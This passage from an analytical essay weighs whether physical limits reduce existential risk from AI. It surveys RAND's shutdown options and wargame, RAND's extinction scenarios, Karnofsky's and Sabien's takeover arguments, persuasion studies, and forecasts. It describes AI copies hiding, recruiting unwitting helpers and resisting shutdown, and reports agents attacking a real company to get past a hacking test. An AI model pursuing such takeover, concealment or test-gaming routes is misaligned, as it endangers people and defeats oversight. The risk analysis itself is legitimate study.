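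The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploding far above the ground produces a burst of radio energy that induces high voltages in wires and circuits below. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small electronic parts. A bigger bomb hardly raises that peak. Each explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would get more than 75% of the peak strength. From this Vermeer estimates that the contiguous United States would need 50 to 100 detonations. A tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would need

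15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150.

The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown time to recover between them.

Even that many might not work. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to a tenth, so the one-centimetre conductor would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Large data centres are often built much like this, and many devices also have protection against static electricity. Vermeer concludes that nobody could know the effect without trying it. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the devices, which would hurt the AI but also the people fighting it. An AI with shielded machines or backups might recover sooner than they did. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, and suggests that cutting the power to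 known targets would probably be better.

The second option is to shut down the internet so that copies of the AI could not spread further or coordinate. The internet has no central switch. Its networks exchange information about which routes to use, and stopping this worldwide would mean controlling most of the large network companies at once, many of which are outside the United States.

Vermeer considers the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses an easier target, because only 12 organisations run its top level, nine of them American and the others in allied countries. But other computers keep copies, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown. A capable AI might not need the directory, since people use names mainly because numbers are hard to remember.

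Physically disconnecting everything would be harder still. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and private lines. Losing the busiest of these would greatly slow the internet but not stop it.

Vermeer objects that a clever AI would find other routes, but a program this large would take a long time to copy over slower ones. At 100 megabits a second, a copy of Kimi K3 would take about 35 hours to arrive. A partial shutdown could therefore slow the spread of large models considerably, but existing copies would keep running on their own servers and could easily exchange short messages. People would have to find and remove those copies without the internet, which banks, power stations and armed forces also depend on.

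The last option is to use other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds, both speculative. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed, and a "hunter/killer AI" would find and remove copies of it. The defenders would have one large advantage, because they could openly use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power. But tight human control might constrain the defenders' program too much for it to win, and without that control it could become a second rogue AI. If the vermin had a built-in off switch, the rogue AI might also be able to use it to disable them. Vermeer still considers this option more likely to work than the other two.

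He concludes that existing tools may be ineffective against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on prevention. This is a serious objection to the claim that people can always switch an AI off. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they could do so early, while the copies were few and still needed human technicians.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

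Early action depends on someone recognising the problem and having the authority to respond. RAND researchers, including Vermeer, tested this in four runs of an exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

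The exercise began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they did not communicate or reveal any motive.

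In the first part, the participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need to work quickly with China to lock down networks. It could hardly do that while mobilising against China, so a wrong guess in the first week could ruin the response that was needed.

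The participants found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they thought the government had little ability to shut down machines on a large scale. It didn't know which systems were most at risk, and it would need help from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. A few participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines in case an attacker had taken over the software. Two of the groups discussed what such switches would mean for security and civil rights.

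Once the participants knew the attacker was an AI, they wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery. One group pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to organise a response.

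The exercise is better evidence about governments than about AI. The researchers withheld the attacker's identity in the first part and decided in advance that the AI would spread, so the results don't show how likely an attacker is to stay unidentified or an AI is to spread. They do suggest that experienced people would lose time working out what had happened, which matters when a program can copy itself in minutes. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on similar sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

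### Noticing in time and paying the cost

An incident has since shown how hard it can be to notice a problem. The research institute METR found in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts Kimi's weights, over six days in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to get past a test of hacking ability, but they attacked a real company, which undermines Mueller's statement that such behaviour appears only in laboratory tests.

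OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company was better placed than anyone to stop the agents, because they were its own and ran on its own models. It could have switched them off, but nobody there knew that there was a reason to.

Better monitoring could fix much of this. A developer controls the computers its agents run on and can record what they do, so it can see far more than a government could see of an AI scattered across the world. But the records have to reach someone who understands them and is allowed to act, and they would contain little evidence of a problem if the AI behaved well until it had copies elsewhere.

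Someone also has to bear the cost of a shutdown. Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion, so if its equipment lasts six years, each idle day wastes about $16 million. At the same cost per megawatt, shutting down all 30 GW of the world's AI chips would waste roughly $500 million a day. The world economy produces about $300 billion a day, so it could afford a pause of several weeks if the only loss were idle equipment.

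The larger loss from a shutdown is the work that the AI would have been doing. That loss is modest if people use AI mainly to draft letters, but much greater if hospitals, banks and power companies can't operate without it. A company that shut down its models on suspicion alone would also lose customers to competitors that kept theirs running. The participants in RAND's exercise worried about such side effects and asked for estimates that nobody had prepared. As people hand more essential work to AI, they will need stronger evidence of danger before they are willing to switch it off, even if the switch still works.

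## Whether AI would need robots to kill people at all

People have already built missile silos, biological laboratories and chemical plants. An AI that gained the use of them could cause mass death without building any robots, and it might also get people to act on its behalf. If either is possible, a shortage of robots would not prevent a catastrophe.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides the feared routes into two groups. In the first, people use very powerful AI as a weapon, and in the second, they lose control of it. Robots hardly matter to the first group, because people who misuse AI can do the physical work themselves.

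### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the collapse of civilisation did not count as extinction. The researchers' hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change.

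Three failed scenarios would not confirm a hypothesis like this, because a fourth might be convincing, and one convincing scenario is enough to refute it. The team didn't estimate probabilities, because they doubted that such forecasts help governments much.

The nuclear scenario supported the hypothesis. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the team thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched them all. A 300-kiloton warhead destroys most houses over roughly 70 square kilometres, so 12,000 would do this to about 840,000 square kilometres, or 0.6% of the world's land. The share of people killed would be far higher, because people live close together in cities. But the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. This limit depends on the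 size of the stockpile, which governments can change. In the mid-1980s they had about 70,000 warheads.

The team could not settle the question for disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover eventually. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million. The team did not rule out engineered diseases that would kill nearly everyone they reached. The main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they heard about the outbreak, so the AI would need another way to reach them.

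The climate scenario was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. People could survive ordinary warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles, but industry can also make gases that trap far more heat and stay in the air for centuries or longer. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The world makes more plastic than that every year, so limits on energy, materials and factory capacity would not prevent it. The AI would, however, have to run an enormous chemical industry without international monitors noticing. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they found it unclear what AI would contribute.

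Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to kill everyone. That is fair, but the reasons differ by method. There are too few warheads to kill everyone, isolated communities are hard to reach, and a huge chemical industry is hard to hide. An attacker could also combine methods, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### Four capabilities

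The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities, and that the attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. the aim of causing human extinction;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep running without people.

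Only the last capability is limited mainly by physical constraints. It is close to what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, and the limit is an engineering one that no present system can pass. The second is partly physical. The missiles and plants already exist, so an AI would need to get access to them, which depends on passwords, locks and decisions about what to automate. The Sociable reports that an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots for a biological attack, so robots would substitute for people who refused to help. The first and third capabilities don't depend on energy or materials.

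Since all four are necessary, the physical limit protects against extinction for as long as it lasts, even if an AI acquires the other three. It protects less against people who use AI as a weapon, because they would supply the aim themselves and could carry on after the AI had stopped working. Few groups have ever wanted to kill everyone, and wanting to is not enough. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo hoped to bring on the apocalypse and had trained chemists and a lot of money, but its attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed fewer than 20 people. Expert advice from an AI might have made the sect more dangerous.

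Vermeer does not think the remaining risk justifies stopping AI development, because people value the benefits too much to give them up. Someone could accept all his calculations but weigh the risk and benefits differently, and still want to stop. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research.

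### Time after a loss of control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to draw public attention to such dangers, replied that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without killing everyone. Conquerors seldom kill the whole population of the territory they want. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that had taken control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time, so it would not matter much that some people had survived the first attack.

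The comparison with Rotterdam leaves out the German army, which had already invaded the Netherlands. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in five days of fighting. After the surrender, German troops occupied the country and most Dutch civil servants kept working. The case shows that terror can make people give in to a force that has already invaded. An AI without soldiers or robots would have to find people to occupy a country for it. The civil servants' conduct is more worrying, because it shows that many people will keep a conqueror's administration running.

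One reader objected that the reply had changed the question. RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction, and the reader thought its critics ought to name a method it had missed. The answer was that whoever rules a population can order one part of it to kill another, as the history of genocide shows. This requires no new technology, but a great many people would have to obey.

More time would help the AI only if it could keep running. If its first attack wrecked the world's power grids and chip factories, it might stop working long before the survivors died out. An AI that took control and left industry intact would not have this problem. The Observatory's argument that survivors wouldn't make humanity safe is therefore strong for a quiet takeover, but much weaker for a sudden attack on everyone.

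A loss of control also weakens Vermeer's claim that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. In the climate scenario, the claim rests partly on the AI's need to hide its work from people, which it would no longer have after a takeover. If an industry run by AI used a hundred times as much energy as the world does now, all from nuclear reactors, the waste heat would disturb the climate roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Three more doublings of energy use would make the disturbance eight times as large. An AI that didn't care whether people lived could make the planet uninhabitable in this way without aiming at extinction.

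### Winning by numbers

The Observatory doesn't explain in detail how an AI without a body would take control. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, tries to in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He sets aside motive, as RAND did, and supposes that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and cooperate with one another. He also assumes that they are no cleverer than people, so their advantage comes from their large numbers.

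His estimate uses an earlier report by Cotra. Training the first AI that can do any job a person can do remotely might take 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy might take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation needed for training could then run copies for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. In other words, it could run 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces.

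Karnofsky assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036. Training runs would have to become 10,000 times as large as today's largest, which would take about six years at the recent pace and about nine at the slower pace that Epoch AI's researchers expect. The hardware could therefore be ready by 2036, though nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce an AI as capable as a person. One reader asked whether a developer who had spent nearly everything on training could afford to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that a project that had just proved so valuable would easily raise as much again.

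The copies could earn money by trading or selling research, and use it to rent more computers. They could recruit people through deception, threats or honest offers of good treatment after the takeover. These allies would hold property for the AI, which could run servers there and later build weapons, while the site looked like an ordinary business to the authorities. Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should worry about these people even though they couldn't set foot on Earth.

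Electricity limits how many copies of an AI could run in secret. A hidden site could power enough copies to form an army, but not enough to rival the human population. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, a copy that used 10¹⁴ operations a second would draw about 42 watts. A million copies would need 42 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre could supply. But 300 million would need more than 12,000 megawatts, about ten times what the computing hardware at Colossus 2 can draw. If computing power per watt keeps growing at its recent rate, they will need only a tenth as much in about seven years, but a site of more than 1,200 megawatts would still be hard to hide.

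Karnofsky expects people to run most of the AI copies openly because they are profitable, and to put them in charge of businesses, vehicles and weapons. The AIs would mostly behave well and wait for a chance to act together. He expects some warning signs, but notes that revolutions often have them too and still move quickly from calm to open fighting.

The argument depends heavily on his assumption that the AIs would cooperate. If they had different goals, some might side with people or betray the others. Another reader pointed out that nearly everyone would have a reason to unite against an AI takeover, which is not true in a civil war. Karnofsky thinks AIs built by similar methods may resemble one another more than they resemble us. The 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July acted together, but they all belonged to one company, so they offer little evidence about whether rival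 companies' AIs would cooperate.

### Systems that people hand over

Duncan Sabien goes further in *Takeover Not Required*, a March 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that AI won't need to seize power grids, financial systems or other infrastructure, because people will hand them over willingly. MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, but the essay gives only Sabien's views.

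He starts with what companies already do. In 2016 Google used AI to cut its server-cooling energy by 40%. Safety researchers once argued about how strictly developers would isolate their most advanced systems. Developers instead trained them on the internet and let them write and run code, and customers connected them to every tool and database they could. The best system gets the most work, so an AI capable of threatening humanity would probably already be running much of the economy.

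Sabien then explains why supervision would weaken. He imagines two investment firms that use equally good AIs to trade shares. One has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns much more. He expects careful companies to lose to careless ones in the same way wherever AI becomes better than people.

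Carelessness is also expensive in real markets. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital placed millions of unintended orders and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The firm needed a rescue within days and soon lost its independence. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to adopt controls that catch expensive mistakes, but much less reason to guard against an AI that performs well for years while it waits for an opportunity, which is the case Sabien has in mind.

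Sabien also expects the growing harm from a shutdown to stop people from taking the systems back. If a hospital saves 100 patients a week and AI raises the number to 200, removing the AI will look like killing 100 people a week. He recalls that after Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his memory. It gave up the idea because of the cost and the danger to life, and people voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead. Unlike that shutdown, which needed no international agreement, a shutdown of AI might need Washington and Beijing to believe in the same threat at the same time.

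Sabien describes the mechanism that Mueller found missing from doom scenarios. But his account is a prediction about behaviour, and parts of it could be wrong. Governments have kept people in charge of some profitable machines for decades, including airliners that could fly most of a route by themselves. Airlines pay for pilots because passengers and regulators insist on them.

### How well AI persuades people

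Karnofsky's recruits and RAND's third capability both depend on persuasion, which researchers have begun to measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which almost 7,000 participants held text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had time and money to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points on average, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

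AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This is better evidence of persuasion than a survey answer, because the participants gave up real money, but it doesn't show that AI could persuade people to help overthrow a government.

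The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months after their conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. An AI that needed allies to stay loyal for years would have to keep talking to them.

An AI also has to get people into a conversation about the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, this moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance.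 A single open attempt to persuade other participants moved their support by 21 points.

The hidden campaign failed partly because basic income rarely came up. Four in ten of the people it targeted never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. People who saw more mentions were no more persuaded. They also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the other participants did, and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect such campaigns by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers.

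Both experiments measured average opinion, but an AI recruiting helpers would not need to persuade the average person. It could approach a million people and need only a hundred to agree. It could also choose people who were lonely, greedy or already hostile to their government. Researchers can hardly test recruitment of this kind, so the small averages are only modestly reassuring.

### People who can refuse

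Sceptics can answer all these arguments by saying that each route still depends on people and institutions that can refuse to help, notice what is happening or intervene. Banks can freeze accounts, inspectors can visit chemical plants, and anyone an AI tries to recruit can tell the police.

Large conspiracies are especially vulnerable to this. If each person who knows of a plan has an independent chance p of reporting it, the chance that nobody among n people does so is

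(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person who knows about a plan has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the plan has a 37% chance of staying secret when 100 people know and less than a 1% chance when 500 do. An AI that openly approached a million people would almost certainly be exposed, though it could still succeed if nobody believed the reports or had the power to act on them.

An AI could reduce the danger by using helpers who don't know what they are helping with. AI agents can already hire people through the website RentAHuman to collect a package or inspect a shop. The site had more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026, so many people are curious about such work, but there may not be much of it. A reporter who tried the site soon after it opened earned nothing in two days, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). In October, Pérez Colomé still called the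 site's success symbolic in *Hire a human* (2026). Unwitting helpers also suit some jobs better than others. A courier doesn't need to know what is in a parcel, but it would be hard to keep workers in a secret chemical industry from wondering what they were making.

People have refused in important cases. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. RAND's researchers considered that an AI might cause a nuclear war by deceiving people like him, by taking over weapons, or through a role in launch decisions that a government had given it. Petrov's case shows the value of having a person at that point in the chain, but also how much can depend on one person's judgement.

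Axios reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that present systems cannot cause a loss of control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The sceptics' answer therefore holds for now, but it depends on having enough people in positions where they can see what an AI is doing and stop it. Companies have a commercial reason to automate many of those positions, such as that of a bank clerk who might query a payment before approving it.

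## What the physical limits imply for the size of the risk

The last of the six claims is that existential risk from AI is overstated. A sceptic who makes this claim has to say which estimate is too high, because published estimates range from about 0.1% to 20% or more. They also cover different disasters and periods, so a limit on robots could refute one estimate but be irrelevant to another.

### The main estimates

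*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences. One question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That wording combines extinction with loss of control, so the answers don't show how much of the risk comes from outcomes that would leave survivors.

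The answers were also inconsistent. Among respondents asked only about people's inability to control AI, 51% put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more. In another group, asked about AI advances of every kind, only 47% did, even though that question covered loss of control as well as other causes. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that such wording encourages alarm. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents, though they know AI, may not be good at forecasting.

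The Forecasting Research Institute tried another method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people debated and revised their forecasts from June to October 2022. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. They had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how opinion is divided in general.

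The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts from May and June for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then.

| Forecasters and date | Outcome | Period | Median |
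|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Open-ended or 100 years | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | Same | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | Same | By 2100 | 0.38% |
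| Worried group, 2023 (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Extinction or lasting collapse | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Same | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | Same | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |

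The tournament figures are now mainly of historical interest, because forecasting stopped a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This miss is a reason to give the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk less weight, though predicting a mathematics result is very different from predicting extinction. After the tournament, superforecasters who were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070 raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%.

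In June 2026, the University of Queensland (2026) announced a higher estimate, from 272 experts who saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. The study defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A single hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute used a much higher threshold, the death of 10% of humanity, or about 820 million people, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Neither gives a figure for extinction.

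Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction alone at more than 10% within ten years. The institute's experts gave a much milder disaster only a 5% chance by 2050, even in the rapid scenario. A sceptic can therefore call Hubinger's figure unusually high without any argument about robots. The estimates of 2% to 10% for the whole century are harder to dismiss, and to do so on physical grounds, a sceptic would have to show that they depend on machines nobody will be able to build.

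### How hard it is to kill everyone

Forecasters often raised the physical difficulty of killing everyone. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a tournament participant who called it "perhaps the most common argument against AI extinction". Sceptics in the 2023 project thought that even a weapon that could in theory kill everyone would require enormous logistics. Like RAND's researchers, they stressed how widely people are scattered. One mentioned Iqaluit, a town in northern Canada reachable only by air or sea. Another pointed out that about three-quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live in rural areas at subsistence level, which would leave more than 7 million survivors even if everyone else on Earth died.

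The worried group replied that an AI in control could first change how people lived so that fewer were out of reach. They also thought that people's failure to imagine a workable method was only weak evidence that a much more intelligent system would fail to find one.

The difficulty of reaching the last survivors explains only part of the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median estimate rose to 1% and the worried group's to 32%. The worried group's estimate was still 32 times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for extinction or lasting collapse.

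Robots were not the main source of the sceptics' doubts either. Nine of the 11 said a specified advance in AI robotics by 2030 would not change their forecast, but nine would worry more if testers found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Some sceptics did argue that an AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. The groups were small, and they gave these answers before factories began to mass-produce humanoids.

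### The share of the risk that needs robots

A simple formula shows how much the physical argument could reduce an estimate. Let P be the total risk before anyone takes the limits into account, and s the share of it that runs through robot armies. If physical limits cut that part to a fraction f of its former size, the total becomes

P(1 − s(1 − f)).

The table uses illustrative inputs, starting from a total risk of 10%.

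| Share that needs robot armies (s) | Limits remove 95% of that part (f = 0.05) | Limits remove half of it (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.1% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 5.5% |

Let P be the total risk and s the share of it that depends on robots. Even if physical limits ruled out killer robots completely, the total risk could not fall below P(1 − s). To lower an estimate from 10% to 1% on these grounds, a sceptic would have to show that at least nine-tenths of the risk depends on robots.

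Nobody has measured s, but the expert studies suggest that it is well below 0.9 for AI disasters in general. PPC Land reports that the Queensland panel thought "dangerous capabilities", which include deception, persuasion, hacking and self-replication, were most likely to turn catastrophic, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what would cause AI disasters that kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. But these smaller disasters are a poor guide to extinction, which would require reaching people in remote places.

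The institute's scenarios don't isolate the effect of robots. Moving from slow to rapid progress raises the risk estimate for 2100 from 2% to 10%, but the rapid scenario includes improvements in both AI's thinking and its physical abilities. A sceptic who expects only the thinking to improve can't tell from these figures where to put the risk between 2% and 10%.

The formula also assumes that the blocked risk disappears. An AI that couldn't build an army might try persuasion or hacking. If half of the blocked risk moved to other routes, the lowest figure in the table would be 5.7% instead of 1.5%.

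### Extinction or permanent loss of control

Physical limits reduce the risk of extinction much more than the risk of permanent loss of control. AI's dependence on human workers blocks far more routes to extinction than a shortage of robots does, because it restrains any rogue AI that aims to survive, whatever weapon it has. This dependence might block 90% of the risk of extinction caused by such an AI, but a much smaller share of the risk from people who misuse AI.

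For loss of control, s might be only 0.2, because people could keep the power stations running under an AI's direction. The physical limits could therefore lower an estimate of extinction risk from 10% to about 1.5%, but lower an estimate of the risk of losing control only from 10% to about 8%.

Forecasts that count deaths leave out a takeover in which most people survive. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Permanent AI control over eight billion people with a working economy would not count, so the 0.12% figure doesn't show that loss of control is unlikely.

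Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace people as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics, which suggests that many of the sceptics expected people to lose their dominant position eventually. That would not necessarily be a catastrophe, since people might hand over power willingly and be content with the result.

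AISafety.info argues that people who survived a takeover would die out later, as the AI's growing industry made the Earth uninhabitable. One of its stated assumptions is that the AI doesn't care about people even a little. The argument also requires that industry can grow without human workers. If physical limits meant the AI still needed those workers, the survivors would be much safer, though not free.

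### Ten years or a hundred

The effect of a temporary limit depends on the period that the estimate covers. Suppose that limits on robots last 15 years and remove 95% of the robot risk during that time, and that the risk would otherwise be the same every year. An estimate for the next ten years would get the full reduction. Over a century, the fraction of the robot risk that remains is

f = (15 × 0.05 + 85 × 1) / 100 ≈ 0.86.

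Even if nine-tenths of the risk depended on robots, a 10% risk over the century would fall only to 8.7%. If the limits lasted 50 years, which is Timothy B. Lee's median forecast for self-sufficient AI, the risk would fall to 5.7%.

The risk may instead be concentrated in the near future. The worried group in 2023 put most of it before 2100. If nearly all of it fell within the next 20 years, a physical limit that lasted 50 years would remove most of the part that depends on robots. The physical argument is therefore strongest against people who expect a violent takeover soon. It is much weaker against the institute's estimates for rapid progress, which rise from 5% by 2050 to 10% by 2100. About half of that risk comes after 2050, and a limit that ended in 2050 would hardly affect that half.

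The later sceptics expect advanced AI to arrive, the less they can rely on today's shortage of robots. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, put the midpoint for its arrival at 2050. The definition covered only mainly non-physical work, but by 2050 humanoid robot production could have passed 100 million a year even if it grew no faster than electric car sales did.

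### What a delay is worth

If physical limits only postpone the danger, their value depends on what people do in the meantime. Suppose that in each year of delay there is a chance c that people develop and adopt a safeguard that removes the risk. After n years, the fraction of the risk that remains is

(1 − c)ⁿ.

A 20-year delay cuts a 10% risk to 3.6% if c is 5%, but only to 9.0% if c is 0.5%. These inputs are also illustrative, but they show why two people who agree on how long robots will take can disagree about how much the delay reduces the risk.

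Optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought that rapid progress was more dangerous because it left society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before one killed 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if it did, an even chance that this would happen by 2035. Experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

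Slow industrial growth could give people good warning, because mines, power stations and robot factories take years to build and are hard to hide. If a takeover needed ten million robots, governments could see the first million and restrict production. One of the 2023 sceptics compared society's reaction to harmful AI to an immune system. The worried group answered that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that governments had not done enough about nuclear weapons or climate change.

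But the number of robots is a useful warning only if people don't mistake it for ordinary commercial success. Loss of control through software might produce no physical signs. Participants in a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) thought loss of control might appear as a lasting pattern of behaviour that was hard to detect or reverse, rather than as isolated errors. Many of them wanted governments to prepare early because nobody knows the timetable.

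A delay can also make correction harder, because switching AI off becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it. Slow physical change therefore helps most if people improve their control of AI before that happens.

### Sceptical arguments that don't depend on physics

Someone could reject the physical argument and still think the risk is low. Grace (2022) lists many reasons in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, and hardly any are about energy or materials.

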